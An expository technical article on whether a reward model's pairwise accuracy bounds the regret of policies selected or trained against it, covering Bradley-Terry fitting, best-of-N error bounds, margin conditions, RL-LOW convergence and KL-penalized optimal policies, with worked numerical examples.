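# When a reward model's pairwise accuracy bounds the regret of the policy optimized against it

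## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and regret

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can choose the better of two answers. The developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgement, either to select one of several answers or to train the language model. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

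Developers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. But they ultimately want good answers from the policy that they select or train with it. A policy is any rule that gives a probability to each answer for a prompt, such as a language model. Theorists measure the shortfall in those answers as regret, which is the true quality that some comparison policy would have achieved minus the quality achieved. High accuracy guarantees low regret only under certain conditions, which are narrower than one might guess.

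### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how the comparison data is usually gathered, using OpenAI's 2022 language model InstructGPT as the example. The developers take prompts from an existing dataset, have existing models write K answers to each, and ask a human labeller to rank them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

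Getting from winners and losers to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that states how much people really want it. The probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-t)}.$$

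When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better answer's chance rises to 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and to 88% when it is higher by 2.

The reward model $\hat r$, usually a neural network, learns by maximum likelihood. Write $y_i^w$ for the answer that the labeller chose in the $i$-th pair and $y_i^l$ for the one that lost. Training minimizes

$$L(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^w) - \hat r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

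This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out when it warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the loss, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a term depending only on the prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy under the penalized training objective given below.

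*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and labellers judge each pair independently. In practice, data often violate these conditions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula's S-shaped curve from an assumption about labellers' noise. Each labeller sees the true reward plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. If that difference were Gaussian, the curve would be Gaussian too, which gives the older Thurstone model.

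When data follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews the long literature on this result, but that literature is mostly about a few players who meet often. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public arena that ranks chatbots, where 130 language models had played more than 1.7 million matches, over 26,000 each on average. They contrast this with reward modelling, where an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict the scores of new answers from their features. It will get some of them wrong, and everything below concerns the consequences of those errors.

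A more basic doubt is whether $r^*$ exists. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear what a numerical true reward could mean beyond the order it induces. Experimenters get around this by using a strong reward model as the true reward, relabeling the preference data with it, and training a second, weaker reward model on the new labels. They can then inspect both functions. However, the results concern a machine-made true reward, which may well be easier for another reward model to imitate than human preferences are.

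### Two ways to use the scores

Best-of-N, the simpler way to use a reward model, needs no training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as drawing N answers independently from a base policy $\pi_0$, scoring each with the reward model, and returning the answer with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization. The reward model has no influence at N = 1, while at N = 1,000 the returned answer is far out in the upper tail of the scores. The procedure can raise the probability of any given answer to at most N times its probability under the base policy, because an answer must be among the N draws to be returned.

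Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so squaring a set of positive scores or multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which answer it selects. Sun and colleagues build on this to argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so its scores can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. This is probably the strongest argument for judging reward models by accuracy.

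Training is the other use. Starting from $\pi_0$, the developers adjust the parameters of the language model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective, which the new policy $\pi$ should make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

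The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over answers from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that $\pi_0$ rarely gave. The coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising the score is meant to raise the true reward, while the penalty is meant to preserve what the base policy had already learned.

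Developers maximize this objective with policy gradient methods, which sample answers from the current policy, score them, and raise the probability of those scoring above the policy's current average. Of these methods, PPO, RLOO and GRPO appear most often in the experiments. Unlike in best-of-N, the size of the scores matters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, so two reward models that order all answers identically can lead to different trained policies.

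### Pairwise accuracy and its pair distribution

Fix a prompt $x$ and a distribution $D$ over pairs of answers to it. Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of $\hat r$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(\hat r) = \mathbb{P}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

and average over prompts to get a single figure. A tie under one function counts as correct only if the other function ties as well. Sriraman and Block work with the error rate instead and charge half a mistake when only one of the two functions ties. Where ties have probability zero, their error is exactly one minus the accuracy on the same pairs. A scorer that guesses at random gets 0.5.

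A reward model's pairwise accuracy depends on $D$, the distribution from which the pairs are drawn. Benchmarks draw pairs from stored answers written by various models, so they measure off-policy accuracy. On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs from the policy being optimized, and the two can differ widely. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on stored answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It scored 0.762 on UltraFeedback pairs but 0.587, not far above guessing, on pairs from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they meant to train. A second reward model, trained only on Pythia's own answers, was less accurate than the first on UltraFeedback pairs, at 0.630, but more accurate on Pythia pairs, at 0.660.

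Accuracy measured on the base policy's answers also stops being on-policy as training changes the policy. Best-of-N sampling leaves the base policy unchanged, but the answers it returns are not typical of that policy.

Benchmarks check a reward model against preference labels, since nobody can query the true reward $r^*$. If each pair is labelled once, by someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model, then even $r^*$ would match the labels only 73% of the time on pairs with a true gap of 1. An accuracy of 0.75 on human labels therefore does not translate directly into an error rate of 0.25 against $r^*$. The theorems are stated in terms of error against $r^*$, which in practice only the simulated experiments can measure.

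### Regret and its comparison policy

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy, averaged over prompts and over the answers that it gives. The regret of $\pi$ against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\pi_c) = J(\pi_c) - J(\pi).$$

Without naming $\pi_c$ the number means nothing, and authors choose differently.

Zhu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use the most demanding comparison, the best possible policy, which gives the answer with the highest true reward to every prompt. Huang and colleagues allow any comparison policy, but their guarantees weaken as coverage gets worse, that is, as the comparison policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gives. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compare with the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the base policy. They divide the regret by the difference in true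 reward between the best and worst policies in that range, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Since nobody can compute that optimum for a language model, they instead run the same optimization twice with the same settings, once on the reward model and once on the simulated true reward, and report what fraction of the second run's gain the first run achieved. This fraction is called the normalised drop ratio, although a value of 1 means that nothing was lost. When the optimization is best-of-N, the comparison policy in the second run picks the answer with the highest true reward from the same draws.

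A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the true rewards of the base policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one answer that has a reward of 10 and appears once in a million draws. With a perfect reward model, best-of-4 achieves an expected true reward of about 0.8.

| Comparison policy | Its true reward | Regret of best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 under the true reward | 0.8 | 0 |
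| A random draw from the base policy's top 1% of answers | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| The best possible policy | 10 | 9.2 |

The accuracy is 100% in every row. The regret in the last row is large because the base policy almost never produces the brilliant answer, and no improvement to the reward model would remove that regret.

Sriraman and Block also change the quantity inside the regret, replacing expected true reward with win rate: the probability that an answer from $\pi$ has a higher true reward than an independent answer from the base policy, with ties counting half. In the example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.8 and the best possible policy has a win rate of almost exactly 1, so the regret falls from 9.2 to 0.2. It falls because win rate reflects whether the brilliant answer beats the others, but not by how much. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons and developers often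 evaluate by comparisons, so measuring expected reward would require information that nobody collected. That seems reasonable for chat, but less so where a rare answer could be disastrous, since a disaster and a mild disappointment each count as one lost comparison.

### From accuracy to regret

The central question can now take an exact form. Suppose that a reward model has accuracy $1-e$ on a pair distribution $D$. For which optimization methods, and under which assumptions on the base policy, the comparison policy and the two reward functions, is there a function $f$ that shrinks to zero with $e$ and satisfies

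$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\pi_c) \le f(e)$$

for the policy $\pi$ that the method produces?

Multiplying the true reward by 1,000 preserves the order of every pair, so $e$ stays the same, but any nonzero regret in expected reward grows a thousandfold. No function of $e$ alone can therefore bound regret in expected reward. A theorem has to include the range of the true reward, normalize the regret as Wen and colleagues do, or use win rate instead. The example shows that it must also limit how far the comparison policy may stray from what the base policy can produce.

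A bound on regret based on pairwise accuracy must hold for every reward model with accuracy $1-e$, including the one whose errors cause the most regret. Experiments measure regret only for reward models that someone has trained. A counterexample can therefore rule out a bound even if most trained reward models lead to low regret, and a strong correlation between accuracy and regret in an experiment doesn't guarantee that the next reward model will follow the same pattern.

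Pairwise accuracy is an incomplete guide to regret for three reasons. First, it is an average over mostly ordinary pairs, whereas optimization pushes the policy toward answers with extreme scores. Second, regret depends on the size of reward differences, which accuracy ignores. Some theorems therefore replace accuracy with a measure that takes size into account, such as the STARC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that do not affect how they order policies. Third, accuracy does not show how fast training will go, which depends partly on how widely the scores vary across the current policy's answers (the reward variance).

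## When accuracy bounds regret: choosing among N samples

Best-of-N is the natural place to start looking for a bound because it uses only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model orders every pair of answers to a prompt as the true reward does, no other reward model gives best-of-N a higher expected true reward. This is because the highest-scoring answer among any N draws also has the highest true reward, so best-of-N always returns the best draw.

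For a fixed base policy and N, the proposition gives zero regret against best-of-N under the true reward. It does not cover the regret that comes from good answers the base policy rarely produces. The reward model must also be perfectly accurate on-policy, and the result applies only to selection. When developers train with policy gradients instead, a perfectly accurate reward model can make progress arbitrarily slow.

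### A bound that grows with the number of pairs

No real reward model is perfectly accurate, so the useful question is how fast regret grows once there are errors. The answer below is an elementary calculation and not a published theorem. Let the true reward lie between 0 and $R$, and let $e$ be the probability that the reward model misorders two independent draws from the base policy. Suppose that best-of-N returns one answer although another draw has a higher true reward. The reward model must have scored the returned answer at least as high as the better one, so it misordered that pair. A wrong choice therefore requires at least one misordered pair among the draws. N draws contain $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, each with probability $e$ of being in the wrong order, and a wrong choice costs at most $R$. Hence, against best-of-N under the true reward,

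$$\mathrm{Reg} \le R\,e\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

For any fixed N, the right-hand side goes to zero as $e$ does. The bound assumes nothing about the two reward functions except the range of the true one. Because it is linear in $e$, it also holds when averaged over prompts. Sriraman and Block prove that pairwise error, even together with a measure of how far the comparison policy differs from the base policy, cannot bound regret in expected reward uniformly over all problems. The inequality above does not conflict with their result, because it also contains $R$.

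With N = 2 there is no need for an inequality. The two draws form a single pair. If the reward model orders it correctly, nothing is lost, and if not, the loss is the gap in true reward. Leaving ties aside, the regret is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\hat r \text{ misorders } y, y'\}\Big],$$

which equals $e$ times the average gap on the misordered pairs. Two reward models with 70% accuracy can therefore differ enormously. If one errs on pairs with an average gap of 0.01 and the other on pairs with an average gap of 0.5, their regrets are 0.003 and 0.15. The same reasoning improves the general bound, where the average gap on misordered pairs can replace $R$. But accuracy doesn't reveal that average, so anyone who knows only the accuracy is stuck with $R$.

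Because of the factor $N(N-1)/2$, the guarantee requires very high on-policy accuracy. The table gives the accuracy at which the bound guarantees regret of at most a tenth of $R$.

| N | Pairs among the draws | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 98.3% |
| 16 | 120 | 99.92% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99.998% |

The highest on-policy accuracy among the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained was 0.660. Even at that accuracy, the bound is $0.34R$ at N = 2 and $1.02R$ at N = 3. Regret cannot exceed $R$, so the bound is uninformative for three or more samples.

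Regret can be low even when the guarantee is empty. Sriraman and Block describe a base policy that gives one good answer with probability $p$ and otherwise an answer worth between 0 and some tiny $\varepsilon/2$. Two draws are both low with probability $(1-p)^2$. If $p = 0.1$ and a reward model ranks the good answer first but orders the low ones at random, it gets half of the low pairs wrong. Its accuracy is then 59.5%, about what Razin and colleagues measured for their least accurate reward model. Yet best-of-N loses at most $\varepsilon/2$ for any N. The open question is whether regret can be high when accuracy is in the high nineties.

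### Rare answers in large samples

Suppose answer a has a true reward of 1, answer b has a true reward just above 0, and each has probability 0.01 under the base policy. Every other answer is worth slightly less than b. The reward model orders every pair correctly except a and b, where it scores b higher. Two draws from the base policy consist of one a and one b with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.98%.

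Among 100 draws, however, a and b both appear with probability 0.40, and whenever they do, best-of-100 under the reward model returns b. Under the true reward, it would return a whenever a appears, which happens with probability 0.63. A single swapped pair therefore loses about 0.40 of the attainable 0.63.

The pairwise bound gives 0.99 here, so it overstates the loss by a factor of about 2.5. With ten draws, the bound is 0.0090 and the actual regret is 0.0083. The bound stays close to the regret as long as N is small compared with 100, the number of draws in which $a$ is expected to appear once. So no bound in terms of $e$, N and $R$ can improve on the leading term. The safe number of draws grows only as $1/\sqrt{e}$, so a developer who wants ten times as many draws must reduce errors by a factor of 100.

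The swap barely lowers accuracy because accuracy weights each pair by the product of its members' probabilities, and both are small here. Best-of-N doesn't apply this weighting, and with enough draws it is likely to sample both members of the swapped pair. In this example, the expected true reward rises from 0.01 at N = 1 to about 0.25 near N = 69, then falls toward zero as b becomes more likely to be among the draws too.

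Overrating a rare, terrible answer is a more worrying error in practice. Suppose the base policy gives one terrible answer, worth 0, with probability 0.01, and all its other answers are worth about 1. The reward model scores the terrible answer highest and orders the rest correctly. It misorders only the pairs that contain the terrible answer exactly once, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 2%, of all pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%. Yet best-of-100 returns the terrible answer 63% of the time, and best-of-500 more than 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the base policy alone.

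This example does not depend on the figure of 98%. If the terrible answer has probability $q$, the accuracy is about $1-2q$, and best-of-N returns the answer with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. An accuracy of 99.9999% still allows a terrible answer that appears once in two million draws, and a search over many millions of draws would find it. As N grows without limit, best-of-N approaches an unrestricted maximizer, a policy that returns the highest-scoring answer the base policy can produce. In this example, that is always the terrible answer. So any accuracy below 100% guarantees, by itself, only that the maximizer's regret is at most $R$, which is true of any policy.

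Real errors may not fall in such harmful places, but then the guarantee depends on where they fall, which accuracy does not measure. Consider two reward models with 98% accuracy, averaged over prompts. The first reverses the order completely on 2% of the prompts and is perfect on the others, so its regret is at most $0.02R$ at any N. The second overrates one terrible answer at every prompt, and its regret at N = 100 is about $0.63R$. For a large search, errors concentrated in a few prompts are much less harmful than errors spread thinly over all of them.

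How informative accuracy is about regret depends on how many samples the reward model chooses among. For an unrestricted maximizer, regret depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely answers. A reward model that ranks the best one first and the other nine in reverse order gets 9 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, yet its maximizer has zero regret. A reward model that only swaps the top two gets 44 pairs right, an accuracy of 98%, but its maximizer always picks the second-best answer. With best-of-2 sampling, the more accurate reward model would give better answers on average if the gaps in quality between neighbouring answers are equal.

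### Margins between the best answer and its rivals

The regret from swapping the top two answers depends on how far apart their true rewards are. Theorists have therefore studied margin conditions, which assume that near-ties between the best answer and the other answers are rare or never occur.

A margin makes mistakes about the top answer less likely, but assuming one does not tighten the bound in terms of $e$. When the gap is wide, the scores have to be far off before the wrong answer comes first, and labellers rarely prefer the worse answer. In the example with answers a and b, however, the best answer already leads by as much as the scale allows, and a wide lead only increases the regret from choosing the wrong one.

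*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) shows the effect on scores most simply, in a neighbouring problem where a learned simulator predicts the value of several candidate policies and the user picks the one with the highest prediction. The regret of that pick is at most the error in the predicted difference between it and the truly best candidate. The pick's prediction is at least as high as the best candidate's, so the best candidate's predicted lead is zero or negative. Its true lead, which is the regret, can therefore be no larger than the error in the predicted lead.

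The same argument works for answers. If every difference between two scores is within $B$ of the true difference, best-of-N has a regret of at most $B$ for any N, without the factor $N(N-1)/2$. If the best answer also always leads by more than $B$, an unrestricted maximizer has no regret. However, this replaces accuracy with a much stronger requirement, since no pair of answers, however rare, may have a large error.

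Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, relax both parts. They allow some near-ties, and they measure the error by an average. In their setting each prompt comes with a fixed, finite menu of answers, and the policy picks the answer with the highest score. Their margin condition concerns the labellers. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts at which the best answer beats a given rival with a probability of at most $1/2+t$ must be no larger than

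$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how clear people's preferences are. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the condition stops limiting how common near-ties are, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, near-ties vanish. If the best answer's winning probability is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1 across prompts, then $\alpha = 1/2$ and $c = 2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a similar bound holds for rewards, so the share of prompts at which the best answer's reward leads by $t$ or less is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ the exponent is 4, so halving $t$ makes the bound sixteen times smaller.

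Let $s$ be the squared error of the scores, summed over the menu and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

$$s^{1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

and at most a constant times $s^{1/3}$ without a margin condition. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent rises to 1, which for a small $s$ is a far better bound.

The idea of the proof is to choose a threshold $\eta$ and sort the prompts by the total error of their scores. Where the total is at most $\eta$, the policy picks a wrong answer only if the best one leads by $\eta$ or less, and it then loses at most $\eta$. The margin condition makes such prompts rare. Where the total exceeds $\eta$, the policy may lose the whole range of the reward, but the share of such prompts is at most a constant times $s/\eta^2$. Raising $\eta$ increases the loss from near-ties and reduces the loss from large errors, and the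 best compromise gives the exponent above. (Luo and colleagues sort the prompts by the size of the lead first. As printed, that step works for two answers but overlooks the possibility that the policy picks a third, much worse one. Sorting by score error avoids the problem.)

The published comparison with $s^{1/3}$ overstates how much the margin condition helps. The one-line argument about predicted differences bounds regret by $\sqrt{2s}$ without a margin, and $s^{1/2}$ is much smaller than $s^{1/3}$ for small errors (0.01 against 0.046 at $s = 0.0001$). The theorem's exponent reaches 1/2 only at $\alpha = 1/2$, so the theorem improves on this elementary bound only when preferences are clear enough that $\alpha > 1/2$. A small change to the proof fixes this. If we bound the regret on prompts with large errors by the size of the error, instead of by the whole range of the reward, the exponent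 becomes $1/(2-\alpha)$, which rises from 1/2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1 at $\alpha = 1$.

None of these bounds contains accuracy. The closest result from Luo and colleagues is a lemma in the opposite direction. It shows that, under the margin condition, the share of prompts at which the policy misses the best answer is at most a constant times the regret raised to the power $\alpha$. Low regret therefore implies that the policy usually picks the best answer when preferences are clear, but not when there are many near-ties, because the policy can then miss the best answer constantly with almost no regret.

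To get from data to regret, they combine the theorem with an error bound for deep neural networks. If the true reward has smoothness $\beta$ and its input has dimension $d$, the regret falls with the number of comparisons $n$ roughly as

$$n^{-\beta/((d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha))}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 1/12 even in the most favourable limit, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data. Language model inputs have thousands of dimensions, so the formula is of no practical use for them.

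Their experiment on label quality is easier to accept as reported. They simulated prompts with ten features and two possible answers, and trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons. They replaced the labeller's probability of choosing a given answer with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons. On clean test prompts, regret rose and varied more from run to run as the share of ambiguous labels grew. This supports the advice to filter out ambiguous comparisons, but it is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because the gaps in true reward stayed the same throughout and the altered labels were nearly random, which would hurt almost any estimator.

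### Exponentially falling regret in RL-LOW

If there are no near-ties, regret can fall exponentially with the amount of data. Chen and Tan (2024) prove this in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* for their algorithm RL-LOW ("RL with Locally Optimal Weights"). They assume finite sets of prompts and answers, with a unique best answer to each prompt. They also assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Regret is the average shortfall from the best available answer.

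RL-LOW takes each pair that labellers have compared and computes how often one answer beat the other. It clips win rates that would imply impossibly large rewards, and then converts each rate $B$ into log-odds, $\log(B/(1-B))$, which estimate the reward difference within the pair. For answers that nobody has compared directly, the algorithm writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the differences in compared pairs, and applies the same weights to the log-odds. Many sets of weights usually work. RL-LOW uses the one that minimizes

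$$\gamma = \sum \frac{w^2}{\text{share of all comparisons spent on that pair}},$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and $w$ is a pair's weight. This makes the estimate as precise as possible. Finally, it picks the answer whose estimated difference from every other answer is zero or positive.

If labellers compare only answers a and c, then $\gamma = 1$ for that pair. Suppose instead that they make half their comparisons between a and b and half between b and c, and that the features give no other way to compare a and c. The algorithm then has to add two estimates, each based on half the data, so $\gamma = 2 + 2 = 4$. Indirect evidence about a and c therefore requires four times as many comparisons as direct evidence.

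Now let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an answer falls short of the best one for its prompt. The hardness of the whole problem is

$$H = \max \frac{\gamma}{\Delta^2},$$

where the maximum runs over all prompts and all answers except the best ones, and $\gamma$ refers to the comparison of each answer with the best. Chen and Tan prove that, once the number of comparisons $n$ is large enough, the expected regret of RL-LOW is at most

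$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{C\,H}\right)$$

for a constant $C$ that depends only on the known limit on the size of rewards.

With one prompt and two answers, $H$ is $1/\Delta^2$ and the algorithm takes a majority vote. If the gap is 1, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority below one in 40,000 after 100 comparisons. If the gap is 0.1, the better answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, and the same guarantee takes about 8,600 of them.

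No other algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the exponent. For a broad class of problems, Chen and Tan construct a second problem, at most eight times as hard as the original, that is so difficult to distinguish from it that every algorithm's combined regret on the two is at least $\exp(-n/(C'H))$ for another constant $C'$. In a simulation with two prompts and ten answers, RL-LOW did worse than the earlier pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues on small datasets, but overtook it at around 150 comparisons.

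The exponential rate is compatible with the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate because it describes one fixed problem as data accumulates, while the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate covers the worst problem for each amount of data. Chen and Tan also prove a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound for RL-LOW that holds from the first comparison. With two answers, the regret is the gap $\Delta$ times the chance of a wrong pick, or roughly $\Delta\exp(-n\Delta^2)$ up to constants. A large gap makes a wrong pick very unlikely, and with a tiny gap a wrong pick adds little regret. The gap that maximizes regret for a given $n$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so is the resulting regret.

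For language models, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate is probably the relevant one. $H$ depends on the hardest answer to the hardest prompt, and a good answer usually has a paraphrase that is almost as good. This makes $\Delta$ close to zero and $H$ enormous, so the exponential bound takes effect only after an unrealistic number of comparisons. The regret may still be small long before that, because confusing an answer with its paraphrase adds very little to it.

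Missing comparisons are a more serious obstacle. RL-LOW requires that the compared pairs determine the difference in reward between any two available answers. If they don't, Chen and Tan show that two different true rewards can produce the same distribution of labels but have different best answers, so no amount of data brings the regret to zero under both. Luo and colleagues need a similar assumption. They give an example with four answers in which labellers compare the fourth only once, and the error bound for the scores then worsens in proportion to the number of comparisons. A terrible answer that the base policy gives once in two million draws is unlikely to appear in the comparison data, so neither theorem would apply to the reward model that overrates it.

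## Why a correct ranking of answers can misrank policies

A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy's value is an average over its answers, so it also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score |
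|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The reward model orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But it misranks a policy that always answers B against one that answers A 20% of the time and C 80% of the time. The first policy has a true value of 0.9 and an average score of 0.1, while the second has 0.2 for both. A developer who chose by average score would take the second and lose 0.7 in true value. The same mistake occurs for any mixture of A and C in which A's probability is between 10% and 90%.

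Writing the average in terms of gaps shows why. For any reward function $r$ on these three answers,

$$J(\pi) = r(C) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{A or B}) + \big(r(A)-r(B)\big)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{A}).$$

The true reward puts a weight of 0.9 on avoiding C and 0.1 on giving A instead of B. The reward model swaps these weights. A correct ranking guarantees only that both weights are positive, which is enough to compare two policies if one has at least as high a probability of "A or B" and at least as high a probability of A. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Neither policy dominates here, because always answering B avoids C more often while the mixture gives A more often. The ranking of the answers doesn't determine which of these matters more.

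Best-of-N never has this problem when the ranking is perfect, because drawing more answers raises both probabilities. An unrestricted maximizer always answers A, and no policy can do better on either probability. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that order is enough for selection. The gaps start to matter when something, such as a KL penalty or a limited class of policies, keeps the policy from always answering A.

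### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that maximizes the penalized training objective. For a single prompt and a reward function $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big).$$

(Many papers write $\beta$ for the penalty coefficient $\lambda$.) Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \lambda\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \lambda\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

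$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\lambda\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the base policy's, each multiplied by the exponential of reward divided by $\lambda$, then rescaled to sum to one.

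A gap of $g$ between two answers therefore changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $\exp(g/\lambda)$. Take a base policy that gives A, B and C equally often, with a true value of 0.63, and set $\lambda = 0.1$. Optimizing the true reward gives A 73% of the time, B 27%, and C about once in 30,000 answers, for a true value of 0.97. Now take a reward model with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. It also has perfect accuracy, but its largest gap changes a ratio by a factor of only $\exp(0.2)$, or 1.22. The optimal policy gives A 37%, B 33% and C 30% of the time, and its true value is 0.67. It misses nearly all of the possible improvement, although the reward model made no ranking errors. (Scores this close together also tend to slow training down, since Razin and colleagues show that a low reward variance makes the gradient small.)

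The policy still improved. The multiplier $\exp(\hat r(y)/\lambda)$ is larger for answers with higher scores, so if the ranking is correct, optimization moves probability from worse answers to better ones. The optimal policy then dominates the base policy in the sense above, and weakening the penalty gives a policy that dominates both. So with 100% accuracy on every prompt, exact optimization under a KL penalty cannot lower the true reward, though it may raise it less than it could have.

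This guarantee holds only if the policy class contains $\pi^*$. Suppose training can only move along the line from "always B" to the mixture of 20% A and 80% C, and the scores are again 1, 0.1 and 0. Every step toward the mixture raises the average score but lowers the true reward, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Language models have broader policy classes than this, but they use the same parameters for every prompt, so training cannot always improve one answer without making another worse.

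### Scale and spacing

The scores 0.02, 0.01 and 0 look easy to repair by multiplying them by a constant or by reducing $\lambda$, which has the same effect on the optimal policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty coefficient during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This cancels any uniform error in scale, though developers often don't think of it as a repair.

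Rescaling a reward function doesn't cancel an error in spacing. To separate errors in spacing from errors in scale, we can scale each reward function so that its optimal policy has the same KL divergence from the base policy. The table uses 0.52, the divergence that the true reward produced at $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Reward function | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (1, 0.9, 0) | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 0.97 |
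| Even spacing (0.02, 0.01, 0), multiplied by 16 | 80% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.95 |
| Distorted spacing (1, 0.1, 0), divided by 4.2 | 83% | 10% | 7.7% | 0.91 |

Rescaling recovers most of the loss for the evenly spaced scores, which were wrong mainly in scale. For the distorted scores, no choice of scale gives 0.97 at this divergence. B scores barely above C, so the policy uses its divergence to give A more often and still gives C 7.7% of the time. The loss of 0.06 is tolerable if C is merely unhelpful, but if C is dangerous, it matters more that the policy gives C over 2,000 times as often as it would under the true reward.

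Without rescaling, the distorted scores would produce a true value of almost 1 at $\lambda = 0.1$, because the policy would nearly always answer A. But the policy would also move more than twice as far from the base policy, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

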